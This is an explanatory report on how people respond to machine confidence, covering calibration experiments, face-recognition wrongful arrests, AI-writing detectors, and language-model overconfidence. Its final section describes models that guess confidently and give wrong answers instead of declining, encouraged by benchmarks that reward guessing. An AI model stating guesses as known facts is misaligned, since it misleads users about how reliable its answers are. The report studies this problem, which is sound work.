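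In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin showed people several indicators of a model's performance at once. Displayed confidence affected how accurate people believed the model was. But the model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people observed for themselves, generally had a larger effect on their trust in the model and their willingness to follow it, especially after they had seen it in use. Displayed confidence may therefore have more influence on people who rarely learn whether a system was right, such as loan officers.

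### When exaggerated scores help

If people give good advice too little weight, an exaggerated confidence score could correct for it. Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou reported in 2022 that overstating an AI's confidence in its advice could make people's final decisions more accurate. In the experiment with city photographs, participants who saw unexaggerated scores may already have been giving the advice roughly the right weight, so the two results are compatible.

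Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a neural network's probabilities changes how people act on them. In one task, 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and in another, 175 people decided on loans. Different groups saw the network's original probabilities, a calibrated version, or versions adjusted for the way people perceive probabilities. Calibration reduced the network's error in the rain task from 8.9 points to 0.8, but people's actions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the original ones, and people trusted the two about equally.

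The adjustment came from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat likely events as less likely than they are, and unlikely events as more likely. One version uses this formula:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely it feels, and γ is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. With γ at 0.71, the value that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore applied an approximate inverse of the formula to the probabilities before showing them. A calibrated 80% appeared as about 94%, and a calibrated 20% as about 13%.

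People's actions followed these adjusted forecasts significantly more closely than the plain calibrated ones in both tasks. Something besides the displayed numbers contributed, because actions followed the same numbers less closely in a group whose outcomes the researchers chose at random. Still, the adjusted forecasts' wider range, 13% to 94% rather than 20% to 80%, could explain much of the difference, because it gives people more reason to vary their decisions.

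Adjusted scores are also risky for anyone who takes them literally. With the figures from the earlier example of when to check, a reviewer would skip an output marked 94%, even if it is really right only 80% of the time and well worth checking. So an adjustment that brings people's actions closer to the forecasts could also persuade them to skip useful checks.

### The effect on people's own confidence

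A confident machine may also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 120 predictions about incomes in three rounds of 40, working alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. In every round, participants stated how confident they were in their own prediction, and in the second they did so before seeing the AI's answer.

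During the second round, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's. It was still closer in the third round, without the AI, than in the first. Their accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly over the three rounds, so a participant with average accuracy who came to feel 80% sure would be overconfident by 16 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a fact-checking study in which people also became more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty.

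Half the participants in the income experiment learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the third round it was no longer significantly closer than at the start. Where such feedback is rare, working with a confident system could make people more confident without making them any better at the task. They might then check less even when working without the system, though the experiment did not test this.

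### Confident accusations

One recent experiment seems to show the opposite of deference. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read short statements about events such as a car accident or an operation and judge whether each was true. Participants and an invented AI lie detector both rated the statements on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The more confident the AI's rating was, the further participants' ratings were from it, especially when the AI rated a statement as a lie.

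But an AI's verdict can influence a reader a lot even when the reader's final rating is far from it. Suppose a reader tends to believe people and would rate a statement +20 without help, but moves halfway towards the AI's rating. If the AI rates the statement −10, the reader ends at +5, 15 points away. If the AI rates it −45, the reader ends at −12.5, 32.5 points away. The confident accusation changed the reader's verdict from true to false, yet by this measure the reader rejected it more strongly than the mild one. If the AI rates the statement +45, the reader ends only 12.5 points away, so the measure would also show more resistance to accusations than to confident verdicts of truth.

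Participants' ability to tell lies from truths is better evidence that they made poor use of the AI. For one group, the AI was right 89% of the time. Given a random true statement and a random false one, this AI would rate the true one higher about 90% of the time, but participants who had seen its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. People who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart from its verdicts more. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has bad consequences, although nothing happened to the people accused in the experiment, and participants earned nothing extra for being right.

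### Agreeing, trusting and checking

Most of these experiments recorded whether people agreed with a machine or moved towards its answer, which doesn't show how much they checked. A reviewer who opens the file for every output and always finds the truth will agree with 80 outputs in every 100 if the program is right 80% of the time. She will agree with 95 if it is right 95% of the time, although she checks just as much. Someone who never opens a file can also reject many outputs because he dislikes accusing people.

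Trust is also different from agreement. In the experiment with city photographs, people who saw inflated scores followed the AI more often than people who saw accurate ones, but did not report significantly more trust in it. The loan and weather experiments also changed people's actions without changing their trust ratings. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), however, people judged whether an AI's answers about documents were right, and explanations written by a language model raised both their trust in the AI and their acceptance of its answers.

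*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people can check a chatbot's answers routinely, even when they trust it. This disputes the assumption, which researchers often make, that people check less as they trust more. A nurse, for example, may look up every drug dose without suspecting the source. Checking also depends on how easy it is. A chatbot user can search the web in a minute, while a doctor with a risk score may have no way to verify it before acting.

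None of the experiments with income predictions, city photographs, weather forecasts, loans or lie detection recorded whether participants looked for evidence beyond what was on the screen. In some tasks they couldn't have. *Learning to Trust* (2026) showed people moving dots for one second before they judged an AI's claim about which colour had the most, so they couldn't go back and count. People using rain forecasts saw only the forecast. Loconte and colleagues recorded that participants spent an average of 49 seconds on each statement, but didn't compare the times for confident and hesitant verdicts, which could have shown whether confidence made people read less carefully.

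*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes the same distinction, sorting earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) did measure checking. It let people consult any source while they used a chatbot to answer questions, counted the sources they visited and recorded whether each was an AI tool. The experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's warmth, so it doesn't show what a confidence score would do. Checking is also hard to measure, since the tracking may have missed some visits and a person who turns to a search engine for independent evidence may get a summary written by another AI.

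### Better aids and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI, and he varied its quality at random. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

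Time is a rough measure of checking, because a recruiter may spend it puzzling over a recommendation instead of reading the application, but it measures scrutiny more directly than a count of agreements does. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality rather than the confidence displayed with each recommendation, so his result mainly concerns a system's reputation for accuracy.

In 2020, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans had given a theoretical reason to expect this. In their model, an employer decides how reliable an AI to install and whether the AI or a person makes the final decision. The person learns about the options only by making an effort, and an employer who wants that effort may invest less in the AI's reliability.

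If reviewers follow the rule for when to check, a more accurate program can lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose again that an error costs 100, a check costs 5, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the program is right 90% of the time, each check is worth 8, so the reviewer checks everything. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 20 errors get through. If the program is right 95% of the time, each check is worth only 4, so the reviewer checks nothing and all 50 errors get through.

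The reviewer's choice is reasonable because the total cost is 7,000 with the worse program (2,000 for errors and 5,000 for checks) and 5,000 with the better one, all of it for errors. But an employer that pays a fixed salary and bears only the cost of the errors loses 2,000 with the worse program and 5,000 with the better one. It might want its staff to use the worse program, though it would do better to find another way to make them check. Lower accuracy among Dell'Acqua's recruiters may therefore reflect a sensible saving of effort as well as carelessness.

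### Too little weight

Experts can also underuse a machine's advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave radiologists chest X-rays to read with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, while access to the patient's clinical history did.

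Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who correctly combined the AI's estimates with their own judgement, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, or odds of one to four. If the AI's evidence justifies multiplying the odds by eight, they become two to one, a chance of 67%. A radiologist who gives that evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only the square root of eight, about 2.8, and ends at 41%. If doctors treat the disease only when it is more likely than not, this patient would miss out on treatment.

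The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This counts the same evidence twice and gives the AI too much influence. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was present or absent, but made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain, possibly because an estimate near the middle made radiologists doubt a sound judgement. They also took longer with the AI than without it.

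Two well-known groups of experiments seem to disagree about whether people generally resist machine advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They called this algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation.

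The two groups of results are compatible, because people in the first group of experiments turned against the algorithm after seeing it make errors, while those in the second generally hadn't seen it perform. *Verification Without Distrust* suggests that reliance depends more on recent errors and cues in the situation than on any stable attitude to machines. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

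### What predicts the direction

People are more likely to follow a machine when they doubt their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students switched to its answer 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 36% of the time at the highest. The researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment and did not control how confident students felt, so something else about the students or the puzzles could explain it. The pattern also doesn't show that confident students used good judgement, because refusing to switch helps only when the AI is wrong. But if a confident AI makes people surer of themselves, as the income experiment suggests, it could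 eventually make some of them more resistant to its advice.

To help people catch errors, a confidence score also has to differ between right and wrong outputs. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 students, the AI was wrong on 4 of 10 puzzles. Students who saw its probabilities for every possible answer corrected 37.5% of its errors, the highest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions with help from a different AI, which often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw these probabilities got 47% of the questions right, about the same as students who saw only the AI's answers (48.5%).

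Poelitz and colleagues found a similar pattern with doubts expressed in words. Their 210 participants accepted 78% of an AI's wrong moves in a puzzle when they saw only its usual messages. When the messages also described each move precisely and expressed doubt about the moves the researchers knew were wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Doubts based on the model's own weak estimate of its uncertainty did not improve people's decisions and could make them worse. A display that is always confident, or that expresses doubt at random, does not help people choose what to check.

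People who see a machine's mistakes rely on it less, sometimes less than they should, while people who never hear of them can judge it only by its displayed confidence and reputation. The consequences of agreeing with the machine also matter. The readers in the lie-detection experiment had nothing to gain from calling a stranger a liar. A guard or police officer may have a duty to find a culprit, and someone else suffers if the match is wrong. Reluctance to accuse in an online experiment is therefore weak evidence that guards or police would resist a confident machine.

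## Face matches and detector percentages used as proof, 2019 to 2026

Police use face recognition to find possible matches for an unknown face in a photograph, and universities use detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a student's essay. The companies that sell these tools generally describe the output as a lead to investigate, but in some cases the people who received it treated it as proof.

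### How a face search ranks its candidates

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Many programs then compare two faces with a measure called cosine similarity:

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 when multiplying every number in one list by the same positive number gives the other list, and it is usually near 0 for unrelated faces. For the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.96.

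In a search, the program compares the photograph of the unknown person, called the probe, with every face in a stored collection, called the gallery. It sorts the gallery by similarity score and shows either the top few faces or all those above a threshold. Without a threshold, it always returns a top-ranked face, even when the person isn't in the gallery.

Vendors often present a face match's similarity score on a scale up to 100, which makes it look like a probability. But the chance that the top match is the right person also depends on how many other people look that similar and on whether the right person is in the database being searched.

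If a gallery holds 10 million faces and one in a million comparisons between different people scores above the threshold, a search will return about ten false candidates on average, even if the person sought is absent. If he is present and the search finds him, the list will have about eleven candidates, so one picked at random has a 9% chance of being him. If there is only an even chance that he is in the gallery, this falls to under 5%. The top candidate is more likely than the others to be him, but this advantage shrinks when the probe image is blurred. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false candidates but would also miss more of the people police are looking for.

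A low error rate per comparison can still produce many false matches in a large search. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare official photographs of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got false matches for 28 members, or 5% of Congress. The test involved 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 matched one photograph, only about one comparison in 480,000 was wrong. At the same rate, a gallery of 10 million would produce about 21 false candidates per search.

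The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) objects that the ACLU set the match threshold at only 80%, which returns more candidates, including weaker ones, for a person to review. This is a fair point about the software, but a threshold that low makes the outcome depend heavily on that person's review.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing pairs of photographs.

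### What police checked and what they skipped

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The footage was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), a face recognition search returned Robert Williams as a "possible match". Police then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. They arrested Williams more than a year after the theft and held him for 30 hours.

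A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 examined eight wrongful arrests. According to Fortune's summary (2025), police failed to check alibis in six cases and to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two. Porcha Woodruff, who was arrested after a false match, was eight months pregnant, but surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not.

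Four people whose cases reached the courts or the news in 2026 lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

| Person arrested | What the search produced | Where the person lived | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | A place on a list of possible matches | Over 300 miles from the crime | One night |
| Jalil Richardson | An "85 percent match" | About 400 miles away | 86 days |
| Angela Lipps | A match from the company Clearview AI | About 1,200 miles away | Over five months |
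| Alain Vizcay Osorio | A match to an old police photograph | Nebraska, for a crime in Kentucky | 15 days |

Dillon's case concerned a man, supposedly a regular customer, who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers allege that the investigating officer had already searched licence plate records, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the area around the time of the crime. They say he left this out of his arrest warrant application, along with the poor quality of the probe image and Dillon's denial. Richardson's time cards showed he was at work in North Carolina when the suspect was selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

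An address is quick to check and can be strong evidence. Suppose that 80% of people who commit a certain crime live nearby, but only 2% of the innocent people in the gallery do. If a candidate has a 9% chance of being the culprit, that chance rises to 80% if he lives nearby and falls to 2% if he doesn't. The address would be weaker evidence in the Lipps and Osorio bank fraud cases, since fraudsters may travel, but police could still have asked where each suspect was on the day.

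Nobody knows how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026, while the ACLU counted at least 15 by June. Biometric Update reported that an earlier Post investigation obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used the technology, and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Defendants who don't know about a search can't challenge it, so these counts are probably incomplete. Nobody has counted the searches either, so the known cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

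### From a suggestion to an identification

In another case, a bank's memo presented a facial recognition lead as an identification. The ACLU (2026) quotes the memo in a letter about Kimberlee Williams, whom police wrongly arrested over fraudulent withdrawals. The bank's investigator wrote that an alert "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams as the suspect". In the next sentence, he wrote that comparing arrest photographs with the bank's footage "resulted in the identification of Williams". He had only reviewed the same kind of evidence that the software had already compared. A detective who received the memo would read that the bank had identified someone.

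Osorio's case involved a similar change of wording. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the facts as Osorio alleges them. After a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence, Kentucky, a detective ran the man's face through a search that returned an old police photograph of Osorio. The detective concluded that they were the same man, although Osorio had a different head shape, haircut and complexion. In the sworn statement supporting the arrest warrant, the detective wrote that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the men matched. He did not mention face recognition, so the judge who issued the warrant had no reason to ask how reliable the search was.

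A federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit in November 2026. He ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's account was true.

Police sometimes try to confirm a face match by showing a witness a line-up that includes the matched person's photograph. The ACLU argues that this contaminates the identification, because the software picked that person for his resemblance to the culprit, while police pick the other photographs for their resemblance to him. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups.

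An officer who treats a witness's identification as independent of the face match can think the case much stronger than it is. Suppose police put a candidate with a 9% chance of being the culprit in a line-up of six, and witnesses pick out a real culprit 80% of the time. If an innocent candidate would stand out no more than the other five, a witness who guessed would pick him one time in six, so being picked raises the chance that he is guilty from 9% to 32%. If he is the only close lookalike and witnesses would pick him 60% of the time even if he were innocent, being picked raises it only to 12%.

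A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket manager. An impostor had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Face recognition software correctly identified the manager in the photographs, but he had not sent the messages.

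### Experiments on face comparison

Experiments can show how much the score itself influences people, which court cases can't. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three candidates. They randomly assigned the candidates, all presumably innocent lookalikes, "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

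| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of those choosing someone who chose this face |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The score changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they identified. A second task replaced the scores with randomly assigned facts about the candidates. Of the people who chose someone, 51% chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes, and 26% chose the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time. The first task used white men's faces and the second used Black men's, so the kind of information may not be the only reason the results differed.

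The first result does not rule out that confidence scores encouraged people to choose someone, because all three scores were high and no group saw the faces without scores. About three-quarters of the participants identified somebody, although the right answer was "none of them". Most participants also did badly on questions about what they had seen, which suggests that many paid little attention to the scores.

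Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of a verdict instead of a score. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, who judged whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed one person or two. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told the label came from a computer or from a human, while others saw no label. The labels did not depend on the right answer.

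| Label shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers made about eight more false matches per 100 pairs of different people when the pairs were labeled "same person" than when they were labeled "different people". The computer's labels had almost exactly the same effect as the human's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Likewise, people in the Dutch experiments on advice about teachers did not defer more to an algorithm than to an expert.

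Howard and colleagues also examined whether labels made people look less carefully. They used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell matching pairs from non-matching ones and how readily they call a pair a match. Careless looking should have made volunteers worse at telling the pairs apart, but the labels had no clear effect on this ability. Instead, when the label said "same person", volunteers needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. People can therefore examine the photographs as carefully as before and still give the machine's answer more often.

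In a 2012 study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the candidate prints that a fingerprint database returned to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one. This extra scrutiny was the wrong kind, because looking longer at a similar but non-matching print can turn up more points of resemblance.

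Professional face examiners erred about 30% of the time, on average, in simulated searches. But the effects of scores and labels in these experiments were too small to explain by themselves why a detective would overlook a different head shape or leave an alibi unchecked.

### Why police stopped at the match

The apparent certainty of the "100 percent match" seems to have mattered in Reno. According to Biometric Update, city lawyers' filings suggest that police thought the casino's software was so reliable that they asked the casino to identify suspects. In January 2026, the officer who had arrested Jason Killinger there testified that this should never have happened and that such a match needed corroboration.

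The output in Robert Williams's case was only a "possible match", and Dillon was one of several people on a list. The people who handled these results added the certainty. The Post found officers who wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified someone, although a similarity score cannot identify anyone with certainty.

Workload is a plausible explanation, but the court papers and news reports contain little evidence about it. A lack of time might explain why a detective didn't call a suspect's employer. It can't explain why an officer would check licence plate records and then leave the result out of his application, as Dillon's lawyers say the officer in his case did.

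Police often turn to face recognition when they have a picture but no name. A police captain in West Fargo, North Dakota, reportedly called it "close to a last-ditch effort". The match may then be the only thing connecting anyone to the crime, and an officer who rejects it has to start again. This lack of other evidence explains why police run a search, but not why they stop investigating once they have a match, since evidence that would have cleared the suspect was available in most of the cases above.

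Lipps was accused of bank thefts in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, and both cities' police departments saw the same facial recognition match, so their responses can be roughly compared. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on a Fox News report, says West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while Fargo's police obtained a warrant. The apparent certainty of the match can't explain this difference.

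Department rules might lead officers to check a match before acting on it. Lipps's lawyers say that West Fargo prohibited officers from relying on a match alone. Fargo acknowledges that it had no written policy and gave no training of its own, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Fargo denies that its detective relied only on the match or did no further investigation. But a written rule does not guarantee a check. Florence's policy also treated face recognition as a source of leads, and its detective allegedly ignored that policy.

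### The case for using matches as leads

Defenders of face recognition blame careless police work for these arrests. Biometric Update made this argument about the Post's investigation, and the failures listed in that investigation support it. A search that narrows 10 million people to eleven is very useful if someone then investigates the eleven. A detective who spent two hours on each person could check where all of them were in about three working days.

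A list of wrongful arrests leaves out cases in which the match was right. A match can also lead police to evidence they would not otherwise have found. In Cleveland, a facial recognition search returned what the ACLU of Ohio calls "multiple photos of multiple people". Police focused on one of them, a man named Tolbert, and obtained a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the software. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025.

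The defence works only if the investigation can clear the candidate as well as implicate him. In several of the wrongful arrests, police looked only for evidence that would support the match.

### What "98% AI" means

Detectors of AI-written text are classifiers trained on writing by people and by language models, the programs behind chatbots. They pick up patterns such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities use, divides an essay into overlapping passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. The percentage it reports is the share of the text it attributes to AI. Other detectors report an estimated probability that the whole text belongs to a category such as "AI" or "human".

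A score of "98% AI" on a Turnitin report does not mean there is a 98% chance that the student cheated. It also isn't the result of many independent tests. If a student writes in the plain, predictable style that the detector associates with AI, the detector may wrongly flag nearly every passage for the same reason. Even if the detector is right, the student may have done nothing wrong, because some courses allow AI for editing or translation.

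Accuracy varies greatly between detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written.

Newer detectors can do far better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages by people and by recent language models. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook one for the other, while the open-source detector did much worse. A teacher therefore needs to know which detector produced a percentage. But the test passages came from sources such as news articles and reviews, and each was written by either a person or a machine, while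 a student's essay may mix both.

Even a low error rate affects many students. Turnitin has claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. When Vanderbilt University disabled the detector in 2023, it calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin the year before. If each essay carried an independent 1% risk, an honest student who handed in 40 essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the risk is uneven, so students whose style resembles AI writing may be accused repeatedly, and most others never.

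### Accusations that are hard to disprove

Turnitin advises teachers not to use its AI-detection percentage as the only basis for action against a student. But a teacher has fewer ways to check that percentage than a detective has to check a face match, because an AI detector has no copied source to show beside the essay, as ordinary plagiarism software does. The teacher can look at drafts and the document's editing history, or ask the student to explain the argument in person, but a student who wrote honestly and kept no drafts has little evidence to offer.

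Running a flagged essay through a second detector is weak confirmation, since two detectors trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Similarly, a witness's identification is weak confirmation of a face match if the line-up was built around that match.

In early 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student whose history essay Turnitin had flagged as AI-written, and ordered the university to clear his record. He had to sue to get that result, and few students can afford a lawsuit.

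Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It disputed some of ABC's figures and said it dismissed any case in which the report from Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

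If that account is right, the university treated a flag as a reason to investigate, as Turnitin recommends. Yet some students had to hand over their search histories to show they had done the work. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

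## Language models and certainty expressed in fluent text, 2022 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people began to get machine answers written in sentences, with no confidence score. Readers who don't already know the subject have little besides the wording and length of a reply to help them judge how far to trust it.

### Three signals of confidence

A language model is a neural network that writes text by using softmax to give every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. These probabilities measure how likely words are to follow, not whether a statement is true. If a model gives each word of a 20-word sentence a 90% probability, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, whether or not it is true. A popular false saying may get a higher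 probability than an obscure fact because people have written it more often.

Researchers can get closer to the probability that an answer is true by limiting the model to a few options. For a multiple-choice question, they read the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. For an open question, they let the model answer, ask it whether that answer is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "true". Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

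When a user asks the model how sure it is, it may reply with a number or with words such as "I am sure" or "possibly". But that reply is also generated text and may not match the model's internal probability. If the model states no confidence, the reader still gets an impression of how sure it is from the tone and length of the answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though he was born in the autumn. Each date looked like a known fact, and someone who asked only once would not have seen the disagreement that revealed the model was guessing.

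### How well the signals match accuracy

A language model's internal probabilities can be quite well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had a calibration error of less than 1 percentage point on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The error rose to about 7 points after post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

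The confidence a model states when asked tends to be less accurate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, asked models to give their confidence as a percentage with each answer. All the models in the first tests had calibration errors above 70 points because they got few questions right but still reported high confidence. However, the exam included only questions that leading models of the time had got wrong, so its results exaggerate the overconfidence a user would meet on ordinary questions.

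More recent tests often count the times a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. This share was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the following February. The measure doesn't show whether the wrong answers sounded less certain than the right ones.

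In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about visual details in films. The models were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The check was small, but it fits a plausible pattern in which better models make fewer errors, and make them on obscure points where readers are unlikely to notice.

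Users of cheaper models may get less reliable signals of accuracy. In the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) describes a study of multilingual fact-checking in which smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but expressed more confidence.

### Why models guess

Kalai and three colleagues (three of the four worked at OpenAI) explain confident errors in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, using a test set in which half the statements are valid. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of wrong statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the judging task, provided that the model is calibrated to its training text and that there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday can only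 guess whether a proposed date is right, so it misjudges half of the dates in the test set. The bound therefore implies that nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) shows that, for facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the birdwatcher should expect about one in five of the next birds to be a new species.

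Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers compare models on standard tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

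OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it announced the paper. These were their results on a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

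Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions for each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If c is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when c is greater than t. A target of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 75% requires 3 points. The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its formula. Chow's 1970 rule for recognition systems works the same way.

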